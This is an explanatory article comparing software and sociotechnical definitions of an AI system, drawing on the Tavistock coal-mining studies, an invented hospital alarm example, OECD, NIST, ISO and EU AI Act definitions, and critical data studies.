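# What counts as an AI system: software definitions and sociotechnical definitions

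## What a system boundary is and why its place matters

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in data and produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations, text or decisions. In most laws, technical standards and company documents, the term means software together with the hardware that runs it. Researchers in safety engineering, critical data studies (the social study of how people produce and use data) and parts of philosophy often use the term more broadly, to include the people who work with the software and the organisation that deployed it.

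*A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) defines a system as a number of interrelated elements that work together towards a shared goal. Each element is a component. The system boundary separates what an analysis treats as part of the system from what it treats as surroundings. The environment is whatever lies outside that boundary but affects the system or is affected by it. In a home heating system, the boiler, thermostat and radiators are components, while the weather and the family who leave the windows open belong to the environment. The boundary depends on the question being asked, so an engineer who wants to know why the heating bills are so high may redraw it to include the family, even though nothing about the house has changed. Boundaries can also be drawn at different scales. Kudina and van de Poel point out that "the banking system" may be the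 world's, one country's, one bank's or one branch's.

An AI model is narrower than an AI system by any definition. It consists of parameters (numbers set by training) and an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them), which together compute outputs from inputs. A chatbot contains a model, but also a screen to type into, filters, stored conversations and the servers that run it.

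On a software definition, an AI system consists only of technical parts (models, interfaces, other software and hardware), and everyone who deals with it belongs to its environment. On a sociotechnical definition, the people, data production and organisational processes that make the software work are also components. Rob Kitchin and Tracey Lauriault take this idea much further with their "data assemblage", which includes even the money and ideas behind a set of data.

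### Coal mining and the word "sociotechnical"

The word "sociotechnical" comes from research in British coal mines. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body, was looking for ways to raise industrial output without large new investment. Coal was the chief source of power, and the state had recently taken over the mines. Trist (1981) recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that output was not rising in step with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%.

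Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a former miner on a fellowship at the Institute, published their account in 1951 as "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting". *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (Walker, Stanton and colleagues, 2008) reports that they had interviewed twenty miners at length, along with managers and trainers. Before mechanization, a small group of men dug coal by hand from a short stretch of the seam. The group did every task in the cycle, set its own targets and supervised itself. Longwall mining replaced this with machinery that cut along a much longer face. Managers split the cycle into stages, assigned each stage to a different shift, gave most men a single task, and added a layer of supervisors to coordinate the work.

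The new arrangement suited the machinery on paper but went badly underground. Pasmore, Winby and colleagues (2018), in *Reflections*, describe miners who were now paid individually, competed for bonuses and blamed one another for unfinished work, while supervisors at the far end of long dark tunnels could do little. Trist and Bamforth also saw a difficulty with the environment. A fixed sequence of small jobs runs smoothly in a factory, which can keep its surroundings fairly constant, but the roof, floor and seam at a coal face keep changing, so factory methods are much less useful there.

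Interviews with twenty miners cannot show that the work organisation, rather than the machines or the geology, caused the trouble. Trist and Bamforth had seen a contrasting case in the Haighmoor seam in South Yorkshire, where miners had gone back to self-regulating groups at a higher level of mechanisation. Absence there was low, accidents were few and output was high. The regional coal board stopped the research and did not want the seam mentioned in the paper because, according to Trist, it feared that more autonomy for the groups would shift power.

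Better evidence comes from *Alternative Work Organizations*, a paper by Trist, Higgin and colleagues drawn from their 1963 book. It compares two longwall panels at neighbouring pits in County Durham, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the "conventional" panel, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay note. On the "composite" panel, 41 men formed a single group, rotated through jobs and shifts by their own rules, and shared one pay note equally. The conventional panel lost 20.0% of possible shifts to absence and the composite panel 8.2%. The conventional panel, usually with reinforcements, ran for 12 weeks before it failed to complete a scheduled cut, while the composite panel ran for 65 weeks without reinforcements or a failure. Productivity, as a percentage of what each face could have yielded under its own conditions, was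 67% on the conventional panel and 95% on the composite panel.

In the conventional panel, about a quarter of the team's time at the face went on work that one group had made for another. Cutters were paid by the yard, so they concentrated on cutting yards and didn't mind leaving coal behind for the next group to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and set roof supports in ways that slowed the men who came after. An inspector who drew the system boundary around the cutters would have found a group that did its job, but one who drew it around the whole panel would have found a production cycle that lagged on 69% of occasions.

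The comparison covers only two panels. They differed in pay as well as in how the men were grouped, so it cannot separate the effects of a shared wage from those of shared work. The 67% figure also makes no allowance for the conventional panel's less efficient system for hauling coal away, though Trist and colleagues trace some of that inefficiency to maintenance men being called away to help late cycles catch up. The comparison does show that the same cutting machines can go with very different results, which refutes the assumption that the technology dictates one way of working.

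The mining studies led to the principle of joint optimisation, which is to design the social and technical parts together for the performance of the whole. Trist dates the phrase to the 1960s, when Fred Emery, a Tavistock colleague, reworked an earlier idea of "goodness of fit", but later accounts often date it to 1951. *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)* (2026), for example, presents it as the key insight of the coal study. The reasoning is that machinery obeys the laws of nature and a group of workers has purposes of its own, but neither can turn inputs into outputs without the other. The best setting for one therefore depends on the state of the other, so perfecting one part alone will leave the whole worse than it could have been.

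That is a claim about performance. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, adds a moral claim that designers should give human and technical needs equal weight wherever possible, and that the people affected should have a say. One can accept the claim about performance without accepting that the two kinds of need deserve equal weight, but the claims have appeared together for so long that writers seldom separate them.

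It is hard to tell how much joint design gains in practice. Walker and colleagues bring together three reviews covering some 200 studies, with overwhelmingly positive results, but they also quote reviewers who warned that experimenters had reported almost only their successes. The approach also had a boundary problem. *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)* criticises it for leaving institutions and power in the background. Trist's history gives an example from the East Midlands, where self-managing groups did well until the union negotiated special pay for the men who ran the new equipment. This split the groups, further bonuses split them again, and within a year or two the old system was back. The analysis had drawn its boundary around the work group and management of the pits, leaving out pay bargaining, which decided the outcome.

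Researchers have since applied the same approach to AI. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), for example, uses joint optimisation to study how office staff get generative AI to do useful work through unofficial fixes.

### A hospital alarm

The next example is invented, and its numbers describe no real hospital. Software screens 1,000 patients for a dangerous illness that 50 of them have. It raises an alarm for 80% of the ill patients, which gives 40 true alarms, and for 10% of the 950 well patients, which gives 95 false ones. Staff act in time on 60% of alarms. Assume that they cannot tell true alarms from false ones beforehand, so that the 60% applies to both. They then help 24 of the 50 ill patients:

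50 ill patients × 0.80 detected × 0.60 answered in time = 24

Suppose the hospital can pay for only one improvement. A better model would detect 90% of ill patients instead of 80%, which would give 45 true alarms and, at the same response rate, 27 patients helped. Keeping the old model but adding staff and clearer instructions could raise the rate of timely response from 60% to 90%, which would help 36 patients.

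| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Answered in time | Ill patients helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 95 | 60% | 24 |
| Better detection | 45 | 95 | 60% | 27 |
| Perfect detection | 50 | 95 | 60% | 30 |
| Better response | 40 | 95 | 90% | 36 |
| Better detection, twice the rate of false alarms, weary staff | 45 | 190 | 53% | 24 |

The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a gain of ten percentage points in detection against a gain of thirty in response. But even a detector that never missed an ill patient would help only 30 people if staff still answered 60% of alarms. Raising the response rate by one point also helps more patients on average than raising the detection rate by one point (0.4 compared with 0.3). The number of patients helped depends on the product of the two rates, so the value of improving one depends on how high the other already is.

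With better response, staff would answer about 122 alarms in time instead of 81, but about 28 of the roughly 40 additional visits would go to patients who are well. Whether helping 12 more ill patients is worth that effort depends on what else the staff would have done with the time, which these figures don't measure.

So far the example has treated the model and the staff as independent. In practice, false alarms can lower the response rate, because people who answer many of them may start to respond more slowly. Suppose the designers reach 90% detection by lowering the threshold, the score at which the alarm sounds, and the share of well patients who set it off doubles to 20%. There are now 190 false alarms and 45 true ones. If the response rate falls from 60% to about 53%, the gain from better detection disappears, and if it falls further, the better detector helps fewer people than the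 one it replaced. Testing the model alone would reveal the added false alarms but not their effect on the staff. As with the cutters and fillers, one part meets its target but makes the next part do worse.

Each choice of boundary gives a different but correct answer to how good the system is. If the boundary includes only the model, the system catches 80% of ill patients. If it also includes the staff, 48% of ill patients get help in time. If it includes the whole ward, the answer would also have to include what other patients lost while staff attended to 57 false alarms, which the example doesn't quantify. A seller may fairly quote the 80%, but a hospital that buys the alarm to save lives misreads the number if it takes 80% for the share of patients it will help.

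The narrow figure has advantages. Another hospital can run the same test on the same records and compare results. The figure does not change when two nurses fall ill, and when it is poor, it is fairly clear who has to fix it. A wider boundary takes more work to study and has no obvious place to stop. Mumford describes workplaces as open systems, meaning that each is affected by its environment, such as the other departments around a department or the world outside the firm. The alarm's response rate depends on staffing, which depends on the budget, which depends on an election. An analyst therefore has to choose a boundary, and a sensible one includes the parts that could change the answer to the question being studied.

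### Meaning, assessment and law

People arguing about AI systems tend to switch between three questions, even though answering one does not answer the others: what the term means, what an assessment should examine, and what a law should cover.

What the term means is a matter of usage and convenience, so arithmetic can't refute a definition. The hospital can call the software "the AI system" and everything around it "the alarm service" without losing anything, as long as somebody examines both. However, the choice of words affects what people pay attention to, and a document titled "system evaluation" that contains only the 80% can easily lead readers to the misreading described above. That is a practical reason to choose a term carefully, but it doesn't prove that one choice is correct.

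What an assessment should examine depends on the decision it serves. Kudina and van de Poel discuss an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. They argue that even if the algorithm satisfies some statistical measure of fairness, citizens may still be treated unfairly, depending on whether officials can depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about catching fraud or about avoiding false accusations, and whether people can appeal. This is a convincing argument that anyone assessing the treatment of citizens has to look at the appeals procedure. It is weaker as an argument about the meaning of "AI system", because a defender of the software definition can agree with all of it and classify the appeals procedure as part of the system's environment. The environment by definition affects the system, so showing that something matters to the outcome doesn't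 show that it is a component.

A law must also place duties on people or bodies who can carry them out, in terms clear enough for a court to apply. A definition of an AI system could be so wide that nobody could tell whether the software company or the hospital had to fix a fault. Lawmakers could instead define the hospital's system as software alone and use a separate clause to require the hospital to train enough staff to answer the alarms. The statute need not list nurses among the system's components just because they affect the result. But even if it names only software, testing the software may not tell the hospital everything it needs to know.

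## How governments, standards bodies and companies define an AI system

Most official definitions of an AI system go back to a university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) traces the wording from the textbook to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and then to international standards, American guidance and European law. Nearly all the resulting texts give software definitions. In the earliest, however, the OECD's drafters came close to counting people as components of the system. An American agency also calls AI systems socio-technical, although it defines them as machines.

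### From the textbook to the OECD

Russell and Norvig describe an "agent" that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. The agent function is an abstract mathematical function that assigns an action to every possible sequence of perceptions. The agent program is the code that carries out this function on a physical machine. An agent consists of the program, sensors, actuators and computing device. In a self-driving car, the radar is a sensor, the engine is an actuator, and an onboard computer runs the program that connects them.

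In 2019 an OECD expert group set out a common understanding of an AI system in *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*. The group adapted Russell and Norvig's picture and gave an AI system three main elements: sensors, "operational logic" and actuators. The operational logic turns input from the sensors into output for the actuators, so it is almost the same as the agent function. Sun and colleagues complain that the list mixes physical parts with an abstract mapping and leaves out the computer that does the mapping.

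The list also makes it unclear whether a program that calculates credit scores is an AI system. The program can't grant a loan, so on a strict reading it has no actuator and isn't an AI system. But in the OECD's diagram, sensors and actuators can be human. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the bank employee who approves or refuses the loan could be the actuator, and that the program and the employee together would make up the AI system.

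Sun and colleagues treat this as a flaw, because most people wouldn't describe a loan officer as part of an AI system. The diagram is also limited in how it includes people, since it shows the officer only as something that carries out an output, as a motor would, and omits the bank's lending rules, the officer's training and the customer's right to complain. Still, including the officer would affect an assessment, because a bank that tested only the scores would have tested an incomplete system.

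The OECD's member countries adopted a Recommendation on AI in May 2019, with a shorter definition that mentions neither sensors nor actuators. In 2022 the OECD published a framework for classifying AI systems and simplified the diagram. The new version merged perceiving with data and input, merged acting with outcomes, and relabelled "operational logic" as "AI model". It no longer showed a separate step for the loan officer, although the accompanying text still allowed for "human-based inputs".

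The OECD revised the definition again in November 2023 and explained its reasoning in a memorandum the following March (OECD, 2024). By then, "influence" had replaced "acting" in the diagram, so an AI system now influences an environment, which most naturally includes the loan officer. The memorandum is less clear about what a model is. Sun and colleagues find five meanings of "AI model" in it, including a component of a system, a representation of something and any function from inputs to outputs.

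### Which words changed

ISO/IEC 22989, a common vocabulary of AI terms for engineers that two international standards bodies published in 2022, contains a related definition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted the OECD and ISO definitions for its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The European Union then put a version of the definition into binding law as Article 3(1) of its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024.

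| Text | Kind of system | Objectives | Outputs | What the outputs affect | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 Recommendation | "machine-based" | "human-defined" | predictions, recommendations, decisions | "real or virtual environments" | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, 2022 framework | "machine based" | "given set" | recommendations, predictions, "other outcomes" | "the environment" | "varying levels of autonomy" |
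| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | "engineered" | "human-defined" | content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | not mentioned | "varying levels of automation" (in a note) |
| NIST, 2023 | "engineered or machine-based" | "given set" | predictions, recommendations, decisions | "real or virtual environments" | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| OECD, revised 2023 | "machine-based" | "explicit or implicit" | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | "physical or virtual environments" | varies, as does adaptiveness |
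| EU AI Act, 2024 | "machine-based" | "explicit or implicit" | predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | "physical or virtual environments" | "varying levels of autonomy"; adaptiveness optional |

The 2023 revision made the largest changes. The OECD added "content" to the outputs, as ISO had already done, and added the verb "infers". According to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the purpose was to keep the definition technically accurate as the technology developed, including generative AI. The revision also removed "human-defined" as a description of the objectives. The OECD's *What is AI?*, an article explaining the change, gives the example of a language model trained to imitate human writing. Its objectives are implicit in the training data, and the engineer may not know all of them. The OECD still maintains that one can always trace a system's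 objectives back to a person who started its development.

The OECD and the EU influenced each other's definitions. In March 2023, Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* reported that members of the European Parliament had agreed on a text that was effectively the OECD's. The OECD then revised its definition, partly to suit the law the EU was still negotiating, and the final Act adopted most of the revision. But the Act kept a phrase the OECD had dropped from its 2019 definition, which described AI systems as "designed to operate with" some level of autonomy.

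NIST defines AI systems as engineered or machine-based and, shortly afterwards, calls them "inherently socio-technical in nature", explaining that "societal dynamics and human behavior" influence them. The two statements are consistent if people are part of a system's environment, which influences the system from outside its boundary. NIST also has a separate term, "AI actors", which it took from the OECD, for the people and organisations that deploy or operate AI.

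NIST's advice on risk covers much more than its definition of an AI system. NIST tells organisations that harm can depend on who operates a system, how they use it and which other AI systems it interacts with. To describe the stages of a system's life, NIST adapts the OECD's 2022 framework, which has "five key socio-technical dimensions". NIST is revising its own framework, so the wording may change.

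### The seven elements of the EU definition

*Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) is the most detailed official explanation of any of these definitions. The European Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and issued the final text in July. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. They divide the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements and allow some of these to be present only while developers build a system, or only while people use it.

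"Machine-based" means that developers build the system with machines and run it on them. The Commission includes hardware such as processors, memory and network equipment, along with software from the operating system to the application. It also includes quantum computers and "biological or organic systems so long as they provide computational capacity", so living tissue could be part of the machine. The Commission doesn't list the staff who work with the machine, but the term alone doesn't settle whether they are excluded, since a machine-based factory has workers and a machine-based AI system could in principle have some too.

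The element of autonomy makes that reading harder to defend. The Act's recitals (its introductory explanations) describe autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and independence from people is an odd property for a system made partly of people. The element excludes only systems that people operate by hand throughout, so a program that needs a clerk to type in figures but then works out a recommendation by itself still counts as autonomous.

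The Act says that an AI system "may" have adaptiveness, the ability to learn and change after deployment. The Commission therefore treats adaptiveness as optional, and a system without it can still meet the definition.

The Commission separates a system's objectives, explicit or implicit, from its intended purpose. An office chatbot's objective may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with its work. Whether it fulfils that purpose also depends on the instructions for use, the data, and how well the company fits the chatbot into its customer service. This reasoning resembles joint optimisation, the principle from the coal mining studies that people should design technical and social parts together. But the Commission counts only the objectives as internal to the system and calls the intended purpose "externally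 oriented".

Outputs fall into four groups: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Whether the law treats an output as a recommendation or a decision can depend entirely on how people outside the system use it. For example, when recruitment software suggests a candidate, the output is a recommendation if a manager considers it and a decision if the company applies it automatically.

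The Commission's account of human involvement is confused at this point. It says predictions need the least, but a few paragraphs later it describes decisions as fully automated. The second passage is more convincing, because a forecast that a bridge will crack has no effect until someone closes the road.

The last element requires that a system's outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment. A robot arm that moves a box meets this requirement, and so does software that changes a flow of data. Almost any useful software seems to meet it, and the Commission gives no example of any that doesn't.

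### Rules written by people

The remaining element, inference, is the main one that excludes ordinary software. An AI system must infer how to produce its outputs, and the Commission extends this to the building phase, when developers derive a model from data. The Commission recognises two families of techniques for inference. Machine learning finds patterns in examples, such as emails that people have labelled to train a spam filter. Logic- and knowledge-based systems reason from facts and rules that experts supply.

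The recitals exclude systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This clearly covers a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. Early medical expert systems are harder to classify because doctors supplied their rules, yet the Commission counts them as AI. The difference seems to be that a person specified every step of the query, whereas the expert system combines its rules to reach a conclusion about a patient whose case nobody had worked out beforehand.

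The Commission excludes machine learning that only speeds up established calculations, such as approximating turbulence in a weather simulation. It also excludes simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast, and software that only describes data. For example, a sales dashboard that charts revenue by region is outside the definition as long as it doesn't recommend which products to promote.

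The Commission mentions established use over many years as one sign that software performs only basic data processing. This makes age a criterion, which is awkward for a legal definition but matches how people use the term. The computer scientist John McCarthy remarked that people stop calling something AI once it works, and the OECD notes that the general public no longer applies the label to text recognition, which still uses textbook AI methods.

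The European Commission and the OECD define an AI system in almost the same words, but they appear to disagree about the same kind of chess program. The Commission excludes a program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a fixed formula, because it needs no prior learning from data. The OECD uses the chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate the intelligence of AI systems whose knowledge comes from human engineers. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI, even though the chess program it excludes works by searching through moves.

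It is unclear whether the Act covers credit scoring software that uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method banks commonly use to estimate whether a borrower will repay. The Act treats the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but the Commission excludes systems that improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". A bank could read this as excluding its scoring software, while a regulator could reply that the exclusion covers only tools that make such calculations faster.

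Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, a commentary from the law firm Linklaters, finds that the guidelines raise more questions than they answer. It adds that this may not matter much, because the Act's main duties apply to a few kinds of use, and the sophisticated technology those uses need will often clearly be AI. The Commission likewise expects most AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. This reasoning is reasonable for facial recognition but weaker for simple software used on people with a lot to lose. Whether software is excluded depends on how it works, whatever its effects, and even a fixed formula can do great harm, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients.

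### Models, products and the people around them

AI companies publish reports on the abilities and risks of their releases, and some have changed what they call these reports. Sun and colleagues record that OpenAI used "model card" for GPT-3 in 2020 but switched to "system card" for GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7 in 2025. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, even though that document also covers safety filtering in the product. Sun and colleagues link the new titles to a change in the products, which had once been models alone but now included other components.

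In these titles, "system" mostly means more software than "model" does. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 uses the word the same way, describing ChatGPT as a model combined with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A company has an obvious reason to limit the term to software, because it can document the filter it ships but not how many nurses a customer will have on duty at night.

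Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers that define an AI model or an AI system, to see how widely usage varies. They screened 896 papers and included 37, and also reviewed over 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models and related terms. Many of the definitions repeat earlier ones, so there are fewer independent ideas than definitions.

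The review is good evidence about official language and weaker evidence about how scholars in general use the term. The search covered only publications in English and excluded papers on particular applications, like medicine and education, and papers with "fairness" among their keywords. Researchers who study hospitals, schools and unequal treatment are among the most likely to count people as part of an AI system, so the search probably missed many who do.

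Sun and colleagues propose working definitions for today's neural networks. A model is again trained parameters plus their architecture. An AI system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any additional components. To decide whether something belongs to the model, they ask whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters.

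| Item | Part of the model? | Part of the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers set by training) | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to a finished model) | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | No | Unclear |
| Retrieval database (documents the software searches before it answers) | No | Yes, if built into the product |
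| Input and output filters | In some cases, if they have trained parameters | Yes |
| User's question | No | No, it is an input |

Sun and colleagues contradict themselves about the system prompt. They write that a stored system prompt can be a core component of the system, but their tables classify it as an input and therefore not as a component. The first classification fits their definition better, since standing instructions are part of a product's configuration. Filters are also a borderline case. A list of banned words can't be part of a model because it has no trained parameters, but a filter that learned from examples may be part of one.

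Sun and colleagues also place training data within the scope of the model because it shapes the parameters. It fails their own test, since it consists of examples rather than parameters and a finished product can run without it. Their practical reason for including it is that a complaint about the use of personal data in training should go to whoever trained the model. But tracing a model back to its training data leads next to the people who collected and labelled that data, and the test does not cover them.

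Human reviewers and operators don't appear in the tables. They aren't trained parameters, so they can't belong to the model. The working definition of a system includes "any additional components" without requiring these to be software, which seems to leave room for people. However, Sun and colleagues' more general definition begins with "a machine-based system", and every component they discuss is technical. The most natural reading is that reviewers and operators belong to the environment, on the other side of the interface.

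Under the software definition, a system can gain a safety component while its users become less safe. Suppose a company employs someone to read a chatbot's answers to medical questions and stop the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 95 out of 100. The company then replaces the reviewer with a filter that catches 90. The filter counts as part of the system and the reviewer did not, so the system has gained a safety component, but users now receive ten of every 100 dangerous answers instead of five.

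Sun and colleagues could reply that their definitions serve a different purpose. They want to establish which company controls which piece of technology so that regulators can assign each duty to the right company. They also say that lawmakers should revise or abandon the boundary if it stops matching real differences in control. The definitions do that job fairly well, but they would be a poor guide to whether the chatbot had become safer.

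### Why drafters keep to software

Before the OECD's wording spread, policy documents often defined AI by comparing it with people. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) examined 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions the paper found, 57% emphasised human thought or behaviour, with phrases such as "capable of learning from experience, much as people do".

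Krafft and colleagues also surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019. In the survey of 86 researchers, 65% preferred definitions based on reasoning correctly or achieving specified goals, whether or not a person would do it the same way. The other survey, of 98 researchers, suggested the same preference, but only 18 of them wrote a definition. Participants were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists, so the overall preference is more informative than the exact percentages.

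The difference had practical effects. In earlier work in Seattle, some of the same researchers had found that city employees didn't regard automatic licence-plate readers as AI, although 80% of the surveyed researchers did. An official who expects AI to resemble a person may not report such a device. Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions based on human abilities would direct attention to hypothetical machines instead of those already in use. That worry is dated now that chatbots that converse and write are in everyday use, but the licence-plate reader is still a good test of whether a definition is practical.

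The researchers' definitions differed from those in the policy documents on what makes a computer program intelligent. Krafft and colleagues sorted every definition by whether it stressed thinking or behaving, and human or ideal performance. In doing so, they assumed that the thing being defined is a program. They recommended the OECD's 2019 definition, partly because it covers licence-plate readers and partly because the words "human-defined objectives" make clear that the goals come from people. The OECD removed those words in 2023.

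OECD staff and experts decided from the outset to define an "AI system" instead of "AI" because a system was more tangible and easier to act on. Sun and colleagues draw similar requirements from the literature on drafting laws. They say that a non-specialist should be able to tell from the text alone whether something is covered, that each part of the definition should match a feature someone can observe or document, and that its terms should be consistent with those used by engineers and other countries.

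The first requirement favours software definitions only up to a point. It is easier for an official to check whether a product contains a trained model than to work out where a bank's lending process begins and ends. But the guidelines on Article 3(1) run to 12 pages and still don't settle whether chess programs count as AI systems, so leaving people out of the definition hasn't made it simple. Most of the difficulty comes from the word "infers", and a sociotechnical definition would have the same difficulty, because it too must distinguish AI from other software.

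Documentation is a better reason to exclude staff from the definition. A software company can describe its model and filters before it sells the product. Staff leave records too, including rotas, training certificates and logs of overruled recommendations, but the records of how they use the product exist only after the sale, and the customer holds them. If the definition included staff, the same product would be a different AI system at every hospital that bought it. An assessor might welcome that, but it would be a problem for a manufacturer that needs one approval for the whole European market.

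The case for alignment between countries has the most evidence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, took its treaty definition from the OECD and gave international cooperation as a reason. South Korea's AI law and a 2024 Colorado act use closely related wording, and a Chinese national standard from 2022 closely follows ISO's. A company that sells in all these places can start from one description of its product. Countries would find it harder to agree on a sociotechnical definition, since they would also have to agree on which workers and institutions to include.

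However, laws can use similar wording to define different things. A 2025 California law uses nearly the same words to define an AI *model*, which is only a component of a system under the EU's Act.

Sun and colleagues accept that a technically accurate definition may be too narrow for a law's purpose. If so, they would have lawmakers widen the law's scope with explicit provisions or coin a new term, instead of stretching an existing one. The EU's AI Act partly follows this pattern, with a definition that leaves people out and separate duties for the organisations that provide and use AI systems. The OECD deliberately kept questions of liability and responsibility out of its definition and left them to each country.

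## How critical data studies and philosophy of technology define an AI system

A software definition of an AI system starts where data enter the machine. Researchers in critical data studies tend to also include the people who decided what to record. Philosophers of technology include people too, but they do so because some technical systems don't work without them.

### How people make data

The geographers Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher named critical data studies in 2014. Kitchin and Lauriault (2014), in *Towards critical data studies*, describe it as research that uses critical social theory to examine who produced data, under what conditions and to whose advantage. Dalton and Thatcher gave the field seven tasks, including placing each way of handling data in its time and place, exposing the interests it serves, showing that data are never raw, and finding socially progressive uses for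 them.

Kitchin and Lauriault argue that data don't exist until someone generates them, and that generating them means choosing categories, scales and procedures that could have been different. To count the unemployed, for example, a statistics office has to decide whether someone who worked one hour last week has a job. Kitchin and Lauriault are responding to an older view that data exist before anyone interprets them and that only their uses are political.

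This modest form of the claim is hard to dispute. It doesn't imply that data merely reflect whoever collected them, since an office can misapply its own definition of unemployment and publish a number that is wrong by that definition. But anyone who tests only the software takes all these earlier choices as given.

### The data assemblage

Kitchin defined a data assemblage as a complex socio-technical system whose main purpose is to produce data. The database is only one part of it. Kitchin and Lauriault give the example of a census, for which officials negotiate the questions with many interested parties, politicians argue over the cost, laws set the procedure, many workers collect the forms, and businesses later reuse the results.

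They list eleven "apparatuses" that make up an assemblage. They were writing about databases, but the list transfers easily to AI. The right-hand column below illustrates this with a hypothetical email spam filter.

| Apparatus | Examples from Kitchin and Lauriault | In a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Systems of thought | Theories, models, ideologies | The idea that every message is either wanted or unwanted |
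| Forms of knowledge | Research texts, manuals, experience, forums | Papers on classifying text; tips that administrators exchange |
| Finance | Business models, investment, grants | The advertising or subscriptions that pay for the mailbox |
| Political economy | Policy, taxes, public opinion | Public annoyance at junk mail; lobbying by marketers |
| Governmentalities and legalities (rules and standards) | File formats, protocols, laws, licences | Email protocols; privacy and marketing law |
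| Materialities and infrastructures | Computers, networks, servers, buildings | Phones, mail servers and the trained model |
| Practices | Techniques, learned behaviours | Pressing "report spam" because it is quicker than unsubscribing |
| Organisations and institutions | Corporations, agencies, universities | The email company and the firms that send bulk mail |
| Subjectivities and communities | Data producers, experts, users, citizens | People who report messages, engineers, marketers, fraudsters |
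| Places | Labs, offices, data centres | The data centre; the bus where someone checks their mail |
| Marketplace | Trade in data, software and analysis | Sales of filtering software and of address lists |

A software definition would include little beyond the phones, servers and model. Yet the habit listed under "practices" could easily decide whether the filter works. Suppose thousands of people who signed up for a charity's newsletter now get rid of it by reporting it as spam. The filter learns from their reports and starts hiding the newsletter from subscribers who want it. If the company measures accuracy against the same reports, the filter will still score well, because the test counts the reports as correct.

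Other entries matter much less. The location of the company's offices, for example, probably has no effect on the newsletter. The list works well as a set of places to look, but it doesn't rank them, so an assessor still has to find out which ones make a difference.

Kitchin and Lauriault also borrow the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of the looping effect. Experts and institutions sort people or things into classes, the classification changes how people behave, and the changed behaviour feeds into the next round of data. Hacking's examples include mental illness, where people may come to see themselves through a diagnosis. A spam filter has a simpler loop, since senders reword their messages to get past it, which changes the mail it learns from next. Assemblages also change as people invent technologies, pass or repeal laws and reorganise companies, so Kitchin and Lauriault describe them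 as "always in a state of becoming".

They compare the assemblage with the historian and philosopher Michel Foucault's *dispositif*, a mixture of institutions, laws, buildings and ideas that maintains the exercise of power in a society. They therefore intend the assemblage to describe power as well as list parts. People can also resist an assemblage, as Germans did when they boycotted the census in the 1980s.

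### Brad and the radio team

Seaver's *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* looks closely at the work inside such a system, drawing on fieldwork at Whisper, a music recommendation company. Brad, an engineer on a team of six there, worked on software that takes a song or an artist and generates an endless list of similar music. When asked how he knew whether it was working, Brad said he listened to it.

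Brad would adjust the weight the software gave to features such as tempo or popularity, then play the result. If he liked it, he asked a teammate to listen, then the whole team and its product manager. If the version seemed good to them, it went to the rest of the company and to small groups of users, and finally to everyone. At any stage someone could reject it, perhaps because one song sounded out of place or because the test users were listening less.

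Seaver argues that an algorithmic system consists of many loops of human judgement. If no human is visible in the loop, Seaver advises, "you just need to look for a bigger loop". Even when software learns from data, people have decided which data to use, how much error to accept and what counts as a good recommendation.

Code alone may not explain why an AI system behaves as it does. In 2015, Google Photos tagged a picture of the programmer Jacky Alciné and a friend, both African American, as gorillas. Alciné complained on Twitter, a Google manager replied within hours, and the tag was gone by the next day. *Wired* later reported that engineers had stopped the software from labelling most nonhuman primates. Someone who later examined only the code would find that the service couldn't label gorillas but wouldn't learn why. Seaver and others trace the original error partly to who was on the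 team, since that affects which mistakes a team anticipates and tests for.

Seaver's main evidence comes from one team working on a product that engineers constantly adjust, and Seaver accepts that the argument applies especially to such products. The argument fits less well when a developer publishes a trained model and someone else runs it unchanged on a laptop for years. People chose the model's data and settings, but nobody like Brad is still adjusting it.

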